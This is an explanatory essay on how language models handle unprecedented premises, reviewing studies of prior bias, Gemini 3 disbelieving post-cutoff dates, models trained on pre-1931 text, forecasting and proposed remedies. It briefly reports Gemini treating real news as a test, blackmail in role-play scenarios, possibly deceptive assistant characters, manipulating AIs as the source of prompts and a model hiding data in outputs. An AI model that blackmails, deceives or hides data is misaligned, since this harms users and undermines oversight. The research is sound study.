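Nobody knows the true probability of a rare English sentence, so we can't check a large model's estimate directly the way Ranga and colleagues could with their written-out numbers. We can instead use tasks with a single right answer and vary how common that answer is in ordinary text.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) showed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rows of identical letters and asked how many letters were in each. The model was often right when the answer was a multiple of ten, which is common in text, but its accuracy was 0% for most other lengths. Most numbers never appeared among its answers, although the researchers had spread the lengths evenly from 1 to 100.

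Another task was to decode a word by shifting each letter back by one. Given "jogjefm", the model correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, and then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel".

Bayes' rule doesn't justify this answer. The model decoded the letters correctly, and they rule out "infield", however much more common that word is. The answer would make sense only if the decoding were unreliable. For example, if "infield" were 100 times as common as "infidel", and one decoding in twenty scrambled the last three letters in this way, "infield" would have a probability of 84%.

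Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved performance on some of these tasks. Fine-tuning helped more consistently, even though the test answers never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often computes the information needed for the right answer, but that its bias toward common strings then leads to a wrong one. Fine-tuning helped much less with three-digit multiplication, where every possible answer is rare, which supports this conclusion.

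Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and the tasks are artificial, but they isolate an error that would be hard to detect in a forecast. We can see the mistake with "infidel" because we know the answer. Suppose instead that a model correctly works out that governments would do something after contact that no government has ever done. The sentence reporting this conclusion is an improbable string, and the model might write a more familiar sentence in its place.

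### Text dated after the training data ends

Every model in use has to handle text written after its training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't present texts in chronological order, so a model has to infer the date like any other hidden fact, and it is unclear whether it will generalise to later dates. They suspected that the models of early 2023 mostly treated such dates as false.

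Google's Gemini 3 provided a more elaborate example in November 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. It accused him of trickery, then apologised once it could look things up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when its writer asked the model to edit an issue of a newsletter about recent AI news. In its reasoning, the model classified the newsletter as fiction, partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5.

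Search results didn't always help. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* collects examples from February 2026, in which the model had access to current news:

- Asked who leads the Department of War, it reasoned that the results looked like satire or an alternate reality. It then correctly answered Pete Hegseth.
- Asked which language models were at the frontier, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation about the future.
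- Asked about a show that the vice president had hosted, it reasoned that the results were simulated and that someone was testing it.
- Asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast or a piece of fiction.

These are nearly the same rival explanations that an ideal predictor would consider for the report of alien contact, but here the reports were true. The model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its doubts mostly just slowed it down. Google shows users only a summary of the reasoning, which makes it harder to tell how much the doubts affected the answers.

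Whether Bayes' rule supports Gemini's inference depends on which collection of text is being predicted. A predictor of a corpus that ends in 2024 would be right to take a news story dated 2026 for fiction, a forecast or a typing error. The same inference would be wrong for the prompts people send, because nearly all of them are written after the training data ends and most contain the correct date.

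An experiment by the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind points to another cause. The team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 to measure how often a model disbelieves the date. They trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with different sets of example answers. The prompts came from the training set of Olmo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The disbelief persisted when a Gemini model had written the answers, but not when they came from Olmo's own training set. So the disbelief came mostly from the example answers and was not an unavoidable result of pretraining on old text.

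The team found that the disbelief appeared even when only the answers to prompts that mention dates, roughly 5–10% of the total, came from Gemini and the rest came from Olmo. But deleting those prompts from a set of Gemini answers had almost no effect. The team interprets this to mean that the disbelief fits the rest of Gemini's behaviour well enough to return when no example addresses it. Similarly, after an impossible prompt, a pattern learned from other cases determines the answer.

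The experiment separates the influence of the example answers from that of the base model, which anecdotes about a finished assistant can't do. It doesn't explain why Gemini's answers contained the disbelief. Bayesian inference by an earlier model or some accident of training could have produced it. The results also concern assistants, and a base model continuing a news story from 2026 might behave differently.

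### Models whose data end in 1913 or 1930

A model trained only on old text allows a much better test, because an event can be unprecedented for the model even though we know what happened. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) includes an overview of the field that describes Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text printed between 1700 and 1913.

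The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's response to a question about whether there would be a second world war. The model predicted that there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also described Europe as still full of "smouldering animosities" and listed two possible flashpoints, between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

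Talkie's hopeful main prediction was wrong, but its warnings were good. Japan invaded Manchuria nine months after the end of talkie's data, and Italy invaded Yugoslavia in 1941. Both the prediction and the warnings probably come from the newspapers and books of the time, since people in 1930 were already worried about these disputes. In its developers' example for 1913, Ranke-4B similarly includes tensions in the Balkans among the gravest dangers to peace. These answers reflect the training data, and their quality depends on how well people at the time understood their situation.

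Talkie's description of 2026 is harder to explain. It predicted a Europe of a billion people, covered in railways, with steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the model wasn't extrapolating from the latest technology in its data. The Decoder compares the answer to a Victorian futurist novel, and the model may have followed the conventions of such books. But it may also have used a typical crossing time from its training archive, which contains a lot of older text. One could test this by asking it how long the crossing took in 1930. If it again answered ten days, the mistake would have little to do with how the model predicts the future.

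Individual answers are also weak evidence because a model can answer differently each time. The two teams therefore measured how surprising descriptions of later events were to their models, in bits per byte of text. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, from 1700 to 2025, and found similar increases around the cutoffs of several historical models. Surprise stayed flat for Llama-3.1, which was presumably trained on text about nearly all of these events.

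It is hard to tell how much of this increase comes from the events themselves, because later events also involve newer words. Luo and colleagues' measure also includes the surprise assigned to the year, so a description ending in "1969" may be surprising partly because of the number. Another of their experiments shows that style affects scores too. They took a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene and rewrote the scenes in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

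*Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports on a model of classical Chinese whose training data end in 1840. The model's surprise at historical records rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that make up much of the data from that period end in 1820. Surprise also rose by about 9% in a model whose training data included the test text itself. So a rise in surprise alone doesn't show that a model has reached the end of its knowledge.

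Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. Under the stricter standard, a correct answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The looser standard didn't require the year.

| Model | End of data | Correct, before the cutoff | Looser standard | Correct, after the cutoff | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
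| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low numbers after the cutoff are reassuring, since correct answers there would mean that later text had leaked into the data, but the low numbers before it are a problem for anyone who wants to use these models to study unprecedented events. TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer for only one in sixteen events from before its cutoff. If it fails to predict the First World War, the reason might be that there were no signs of the war in 1913, or that the model has learned too little about 1913.

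Leaks are rare, but they may affect the most interesting questions, because famous events appear in more of the leaked documents and are also the ones people want to ask about. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite their efforts to remove later text. Luo and colleagues traced one leak about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that began before 1913. The library had catalogued all of its volumes under the first year. If talkie had correctly predicted the Second World War, we couldn't have counted that as a forecast. Its actual answer shows that a model can have some later facts in its weights and still answer like a text from 1930.

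Talkie had some success at programming, a task very far from its training data. Levine and colleagues showed it a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. It solved far fewer problems than a modern model with the same architecture, but the researchers found that models like Talkie slowly improve with size. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward by five places. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

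All the model's correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples in the prompt. But no one had written anything like them by 1930, so the model had to combine those examples with something it had learned from old text, perhaps the idea of undoing an operation. This fits the results on few-shot prompts, in which examples supply what the training data lack, but a question about the next world war comes with no examples of the answer.

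### New results from familiar kinds of study

Research published after a model's cutoff offers another test with known answers. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without web access the public plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results, such as how much a programme would change an outcome. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised experiments. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had become public before the period in question.

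The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers that came out in May 2026 or later. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. To judge whether this is good, Vivalt compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
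|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers only the questions for which the random error in the experiments is known, and it allows for that error, which no forecaster could predict. In that column, the model's squared error is less than half that of either rule. The models also gave a range for each answer that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range was a useful sign of how hard the result was to predict.

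The models did better than the second rule, which they could not have done by always falling back on an average answer. They are also unlikely to have remembered the results, given how Vivalt chose the papers. They must have used the details of each study, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

But these studies, though new, resembled earlier cases. Vivalt wonders what we gain from research whose results are this easy to forecast, and suggests that economists try more ambitious projects. A few papers also accounted for much of the total error, so here too a good average can hide poor forecasts for unusual cases.

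Vivalt asked for explicit predictions rather than letting a model continue a story. Wagner and Abend treat these as separate ways of obtaining a probability. They cite evidence that models tend to continue a coin toss with "heads" even if the prompt says the coin is fair, because "heads" is more common in text. A model might correctly state that the chance is 50% and still write "heads" much more often than that in a simulation, so good forecasts don't guarantee good simulations of the same events.

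### Simulated people and new questions

Some researchers ask models to play the people affected by an event rather than forecast its outcome. They describe a person's age, politics and other characteristics in the prompt, ask a survey question, and repeat this for a whole population. *Out of One, Many*, which made the method popular, found that such prompts could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). Later studies found that the simulated answers change with the order and labelling of the options and misrepresent how much people differ.

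The survey company Verasight tested the method on a question too recent for the model's training data. In June 2025 it surveyed 1,500 American adults and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate each of them. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* summarises the results. For Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, the simulation was off by only about 4 percentage points overall, but by more than 10 points on average for subgroups. It did badly on less polarised and novel questions. The novel question was about housing and zoning, and *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also by Verasight, calls the models "severely lacking" on such questions.

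Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this conclusion, but academic researchers have found some of the same weaknesses. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large survey of American voters. The models differed substantially in accuracy, had trouble with subgroups and were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

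The subgroups matter because they can show what a simulation is relying on, even when the overall result is correct. In an invented example, half of the population belongs to each of two parties, and we ask about a new zoning law:

| | Support in party A | Support in party B | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Simulation that follows a stereotype | 90% | 10% | 50% |
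| Simulation that follows a default | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three have the same total. Someone who checked only that number would think both simulations were perfect, although the first exaggerates the difference between the parties and the second erases it. With talkie's steamships, by contrast, one can't tell from a single answer whether it reflects a stereotype or an average.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) goes further by comparing individual respondents. Its measures can flag simulated people who are unlike any real respondent and simulated populations with too little variety. According to the paper, these measures apply only to the questions and groups examined. Before an event, there are no real answers to compare with, and afterwards a poll would usually be better than the simulation.

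A question asked after a model's cutoff may still be about a familiar situation. Americans had been arguing about housing for decades when Verasight asked its question, so the model had plenty of relevant text and still did badly. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate public opinion after alien contact. But the model was weak and the prompt was very simple, and Vivalt's newer models did well at predicting the effects of programmes that nobody had evaluated before. A fair test would describe a real shock to a strong current model whose cutoff came before it, and compare the simulated reactions of different groups with polls from the following weeks.

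### The assistant as a character that didn't exist yet

AI assistants were once unprecedented. Before any existed, developers gave base models the start of a conversation between a person and a helpful, capable AI, and had them write the AI's lines. The training data contained robots from novels, simple chatbots, customer service agents and human experts, but no AI of the kind the prompt described. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this left the character badly underspecified, and that the gaps have shaped today's assistants.

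In learning-theory terms, many different characters fit the prompt equally well. One reader of *the void* agrees that the assistant began this way, and adds that what people later wrote about language models filled in part of the character. Another reply to nostalgebraist makes a similar point about later training. Developers reward the assistant for good answers, but many possible characters, including deceptive ones, would give good answers during training. On this view, stories about dangerous AI in the training data affect which of those characters the model ends up with. Hubinger wrote that he basically agreed with the essay but doubted that discussing possible future problems with AI has a substantial effect.

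Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, objects that people also play different characters in different situations. That may be true, but a person starting a new job can draw on the examples of others who have had it, while the first AI assistants had no such examples.

A more serious objection, from Jan in *Jan's Shortform*, is that the essay underestimates the effects of training after the base model. Base models are well described as playing characters, but training on thousands of example answers may do more than select one of the characters already available. *LLMs roleplay characters* presents the alternative, which Anthropic calls the persona selection model.

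The experiments at Google DeepMind provide some evidence on this dispute, because they examined two other traits besides disbelief about dates. Blackmail in role-playing scenarios, like the disbelief, depended mostly on the source of the example answers. Training on Gemini's answers to a set of prompts that made up less than 1% of the training mixture was enough to increase it. The team suspects that Gemini has a general tendency to play roles and that this tendency leads to the blackmail. The expression of negative emotions hardly depended on the source of the answers, but it decreased when the prompts changed. After training on the same Olmo data, Gemini's base model also expressed more negative emotion than Olmo's did.

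Jan seems to be right about two of the traits, while the third supports the view that something from the base model survives. We can't tell from any of the three whether science fiction was the source. To find out, one would have to remove the fiction from the training data and train the base model again.

The original situation, in which assistants had no precedent in the training data, is also difficult to recreate because the web is now full of conversations with them. A base model trained on the web can learn how an AI answers, including the mistakes and mannerisms of earlier models, from millions of real examples.

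Talkie comes closest to a fresh start. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to train it for conversation, in order to keep out modern ideas of a chatbot. But they also needed a judge to rate its answers, and they used Claude. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process.

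## Proposed remedies and what supports them

Someone who wants to know what would follow alien contact can try to make the premise less improbable, so that the model is less likely to explain it away. Or they can keep the premise and look for signs that the data don't support the answer. Researchers have proposed several methods of each kind, but have tested few of them on prompts without precedent.

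### Asking for less

The easiest remedy is to drop details that the question doesn't need. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post about using simulated futures for AI safety research, advises users to imagine a scenario in detail when estimating its probability, but to put only the broadest sufficient condition in the prompt. The contact report specifies that the second observatory used different instruments, that the discoverers informed the Secretary-General and that governments are consulting. If each added detail halves the premise's probability, dropping all three makes it eight times more probable. Details that are much rarer in fiction and prompts than in genuine reports, such as the advertisement for garden furniture, are still worth keeping.

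The post also refines the floor below which a manipulating AI becomes the most likely source of a text. It multiplies the prior odds of such an AI by the odds that the user's best alternative plan succeeds, and advises against any premise less probable than the result. If the prior odds are one in a million and the alternative works 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), the floor is one in four million. A prompt at that floor is also safe only 20% of the time, so it offers no advantage over the alternative.

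A user can also split a large request into smaller ones and run them in parallel. Suppose a project needs ten independent results, each with a 1% chance of appearing naturally. A single prompt that presents all ten has a probability of 10^−20, so a manipulating AI with prior odds of one in a million is almost certainly its source. If each result gets its own prompt, the chance that such an AI is the source is about 0.01% per prompt, or 0.1% in total.

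How much it helps to simulate the steps of a plan separately depends on how hard each step is. The post gives formulas for a two-step plan, which we can apply to a model that gives manipulated worlds a prior of 1%. If each step has a 1% chance of working, simulating both in one prompt succeeds about 1% of the time, and simulating them separately succeeds 25% of the time. If the chances are 90% and 10%, both methods succeed about 90% of the time. The formulas assume that runs are independent, so they don't cover a mistake that the model makes in every run.

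Parallel runs also require a problem that can be split into independent parts. One run could predict how markets react to shocks, and another how transmitter owners respond to unenforceable rules, both of which have plenty of precedent. After contact, however, market panic might change what governments enforce, and separate runs would miss that effect.

### Ten plausible steps

It is tempting to approach an extreme premise gradually. A prompt could begin with a faint signal, add a second telescope, then a repeating pattern, and so on until contact is certain. But if each of ten steps has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it, the chain rule gives the whole sequence a probability of

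$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

No single step looks strange, but the finished text is as improbable as if the user had typed it all at once. It is also less probable than contact itself, because contact could happen in many ways and the text describes only one.

A gradual build-up can even make a rival explanation more likely, such as that the text is fiction. If each step has a probability of 0.5 in a novel, where the plot has to escalate, and 0.1 in a factual account, ten steps multiply the odds that the text is fiction by 5^10, or nearly ten million.

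Letting the model write the steps doesn't help, because on its own it would take all ten in only one of ten billion attempts. The user would have to keep choosing continuations that lead toward contact, which reintroduces the improbability.

Feeding outputs back in also compounds errors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell about systems that imitate a person. If the imitator makes errors at a rate ε in situations that the person gets into, the result guarantees only that it makes at most about T²ε errors over T steps in situations of its own making, because one early mistake can lead somewhere unfamiliar, where every later step goes wrong. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 100 errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if the person's behaviour had set the context throughout.

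### Genuine dates and sources

Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its date and web address, so that a user could request an article from a particular news site in 2035. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains why labels might help. An ordinary model has to average over the possible sources of a text, much as the ideal predictor averaged over concepts for few-shot prompts. The model weights each source by its estimated probability given the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can influence the weights. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. A model that receives the source through a separate channel doesn't have to infer it from the prompt.

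*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each document began with its web domain for the first 90% of training and appeared without it for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Labels also steered the finished model, which scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

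An address the researchers made up, factquizmaster.com, also improved results. This is useful because nobody has a real address from 2035. But it suggests that a label can work by evoking a type of text, which is weaker than making the model predict what a real site would publish. Experiments with scrambled addresses indicate that labels help training mainly by grouping documents from the same source. No training document is dated 2035, so a model has to extrapolate when given that label.

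Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model may assign some probability to a label being false. They want developers to keep all labels in the training data genuine and publicly commit to doing so. False labels in prompts would then do no damage, provided they stayed out of the training data.

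Even a trusted label identifies only the publisher. If a news agency's label appears on half of genuine reports of contact, one in 10,000 works of fiction and one in 100,000 prompts, then under the earlier priors it raises the probability of genuine contact from 0.09% to 83%. But news agencies also publish honest mistakes. If sincere but mistaken reports of contact are ten times as common as genuine ones, and half of them have the label, the probability drops to 9%.

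Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a more radical change, in which software would rewrite most training text as a record of who claimed what, and when. The predictor would also have to estimate, as a separate statement, whether each claim is true. A user could then condition on "astronomers have detected an alien signal" being true, rather than on a report of it. This would exclude fiction and hoaxes by definition.

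So far the paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to subjects for which the data contain hardly any direct observations. Even if conditioning on the fact of contact worked perfectly, the data would contain no case of what happens after contact. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the ideal Bayesian answer to be a good one.

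### Training in time order and filtering the data

Language models seem to get their sense of the current year from their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to find the year that each of 13 models implicitly treats as current. That year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the model's training data, and it shifted when the data mix changed between training stages.

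Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has already trained on. A question about next year would then resemble its training task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such training is feasible. Training began with text up to 1999 and added later text year by year, with a version saved for every year through 2024. This method depends on accurate dates, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that scanned print with the wrong date can leak later information.

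The main objection is that training in time order gives a model little practice at long-range prediction. The model only practises predicting the near future if training moves forward smoothly, and it has few examples to learn from if training jumps ahead in large steps. The years from 1999 to 2024 contain 25 one-year intervals but only two separate decades. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model that predicts short intervals robustly could learn to predict longer ones. Training in time order would also expose the model to events that were new when they happened, such as the 2020 pandemic. That might teach it something about how societies respond to surprises, but none of those years would include contact.

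A developer could instead delete the training data that makes the premise implausible. For extraterrestrial contact, this might mean removing articles that mention that every search so far has failed or that past signals turned out to be interference. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model might learn to predict the filter, and so expect a press that never reports false alarms. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that deleting data makes the model less capable. The loss would be serious here, because past false alarms are the best evidence of how astronomers and reporters behave after a detection. Deletion also may not remove the doubt. In the experiments on Gemini, deleting the prompts that mention dates had almost no effect on the model's disbelief about dates. Hubinger and colleagues offer only arguments for filtering and time-ordered training, and neither has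 been tested directly on unprecedented premises.

### Comparing models and wordings

If the data don't determine an answer, models with different inductive biases may give different answers. Users can therefore compare models that differ in random seed, architecture or training data. If one model gives an event a 20% probability and another gives it 70%, at least one of them is wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

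Agreement is much weaker evidence, because similar networks share biases. Suppose a shared bias makes every model wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and each model has an independent 5% chance of error on the rest. A single model is then wrong about 10% of the time. If the errors were all independent, five such models would all be wrong on only about one question in 100,000. With the shared bias, a unanimous answer from five models is still wrong about 6% of the time. Training more models with different random seeds would not remove this error. Using different architectures might, but all five architectures in the Othello experiment had difficulty distinguishing positions with the same legal moves. Different training data might help more, although most large models learn from many of the same web pages.

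Changing the wording is easier, since it requires only one model. Hubinger and colleagues asked an OpenAI model from 2022 whether newspaper articles were authentic. It sometimes labelled an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 but authentic when it was dated 2100. It also labelled a story about snow in New York authentic when it was dated July. Someone who had tried only one date might have mistaken the answer for a considered judgement about the future.

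A stable answer could still be one the predictor would give regardless of the premise, so the user should also change the premise in ways that ought to change the forecast. If a forecast stays the same when "confirmed" becomes "retracted", the premise probably had little effect on it.

### Declining to answer

A predictor could also abstain. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a learner that has to memorise arbitrary yes-or-no facts, where knowing one fact doesn't help with another. If it must always answer, its best guaranteed error rate is half the expected share of items that occur exactly once in a sample. If a fifth of the items occur once, the Good–Turing estimate implies that about a fifth of new questions will concern something the learner has never encountered, and it will guess wrong on half of those. A learner that repeats what it has memorised and otherwise abstains never gives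 a wrong answer.

Abstaining on every new prompt is too strict a rule for language, because nearly every long prompt is new. A useful predictor has to abstain only when the features that matter are new, which requires solving the original problem of recognising those features.

Developers can train models to abstain by penalising errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses ten and abstaining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model is at least 91% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with various penalties on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The models learned to abstain selectively, and those trained with higher penalties could decline puzzles that others attempted. The training could reward abstaining in the right places because the puzzles have known solutions. Nobody can mark answers about alien contact, so a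 model would have to extend the habit of abstaining to these questions from ones that can be marked.

### The cautious imitator

The most thorough proposal comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Their imitator learns to act like a person, whom it can ask for help at any time. It keeps a list of hypotheses ν about how the person behaves, each with a posterior weight. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator gives each action x the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it after the history h, and asks for help with the remaining probability θ:

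$$\nu_\alpha(x \mid h) = \min_{\nu \text{ plausible}} \nu(x \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_x \nu_\alpha(x \mid h)$$

Suppose the imitator is imitating the owner of a radio transmitter after contact. One plausible hypothesis gives silence a 90% probability and a reply 10%, while another gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it stays silent 30% of the time, replies 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 60%. An ordinary Bayesian average would combine the hypotheses into a single probability for each action, which wouldn't show how much they disagree.

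Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true hypothesis stays plausible forever. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this bound is 99.9%. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, so as long as the true hypothesis is plausible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would.

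Cohen and colleagues use this property in their 2024 paper to constrain the reward-seeking agent that could exploit a Bayesian imitator after an unprecedented event. The cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so an agent within 20 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 20 nats of the person. The agent can't exploit a twin hypothesis that switches to inhuman behaviour, because a high probability under one hypothesis doesn't raise the minimum across hypotheses.

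The imitator also asks less and less often. With |A| possible actions, its probabilities θ_t of asking at each step t satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

A finite sum of cubes means that requests must become rare, but they need not stop. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at each step t would be allowed and would produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The limit on the sum is also enormous, at about 5 × 10^34 for two actions and the values of w and α above.

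Results in practice can be much better than the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a toy version with 531,441 hypotheses about a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. But most steps required no choice of restaurant, and the researchers had deliberately included the true hypothesis on the list. The guarantee depends on its being there, which they accept will often be unrealistic for real people.

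Requesting help would also be less useful when forecasting contact. A real transmitter owner could answer a request by deciding what to do, but nobody could tell a forecaster what such owners will do. The request would only show that the plausible hypotheses disagree, which would still be useful for a user to know.

### Looking for an approximation

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called the cautious imitator intractable and had no way to test it on a language model. They thought a collection of trained models might stand in for the list of plausible hypotheses, but hesitated to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might miss a hypothesis that matters. This is likely if the networks share biases. No one appears to have published a direct approximation of the imitator since.

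The closest method that runs on real models is probably the one that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed for a different purpose. They want to combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an output y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}$$

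The method accepts or rejects each sampled output by comparing the probabilities that several models give it, and abstains after R rejections. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With three models and s = 2, an output that all three consider equally likely always passes. If one model gives an output a probability of 90% and the other two give it 0.1%, it passes only 0.3% of the time.

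In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when it had one try, and on none when it had four.

The algorithm suits short answers, such as yes or no, better than long texts. Even harmless language models may spread their probability over very different wordings of a long text, which would make the algorithm abstain for reasons unrelated to the question. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that sometimes returns its best candidate after failing to reach agreement. This makes the system more useful as a product, but someone checking whether an answer has support could no longer rely on the algorithm to abstain when it doesn't.

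### Estimating very small probabilities

A model may fail badly on so few versions of a prompt that ordinary testing misses the problem. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the rates of rare outputs in small transformers with one to four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and chose output tokens that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

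Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose an output has a true rate of 10^−8, and the inputs that cause it are a million times more common in the new distribution. About 655 of the 65,536 runs will then produce it. Counting each as a millionth of a case gives an estimate of 10^−8.

The alternative is to extrapolate from the network's internal activity. One method splits the activity into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the output. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the same work, explains that this can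 be infeasible even when the rate is easy to estimate by other means.

These methods could help find rare breakdowns, but they measure only what the model does, not what it should do. They also need a precisely defined input distribution. Wu and Hilton chose every input token independently and looked at a single output token, a much simpler setting than a news report and its continuation. ARC suggests using another generative model to supply the inputs, but for contact reports, that model would have the same gap in its data.

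### Checking the contact report

A user can apply several of these checks to the contact report today. They would first cut it down to a confirmed artificial signal from another star, and ask about particular outcomes instead of requesting a long story. If the model had trained with labels, they would add a date and a source. They could then put the same questions to three models from different developers, and reword the premise for one of them. The answers might look like these invented ones:

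| | Press conference within a week | Someone replies to the signal within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 15% |
| Model B | 95% | 70% |
| Model C | 98% | 40% |
| Model A, premise reworded | 96% | 55% |
| Lowest probability of yes | 95% | 15% |
| Lowest probability of no | 2% | 30% |
| Remainder | 3% | 55% |

The last three rows apply the cautious imitator's rule to these four answers. For the press conference, almost none of the probability remains, and the agreement is credible because past announcements provide many similar cases. For the reply, more than half remains, and the models give no reliable answer. Rewording alone moved model A's answer by 40 points, so its original 15% deserves little weight.

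If all four answers about the reply had been close to 15%, the user would still need to rule out the possibility that the models were all giving a default figure. They could ask the same question about a signal that astronomers have traced to a faulty receiver. Few people would reply to a signal they knew was caused by a fault, so if the models still gave 15%, their estimates would depend little on whether contact had occurred. If the figure fell to nearly zero, the models would be taking the premise into account, though their estimates could still share an error about how people would behave.
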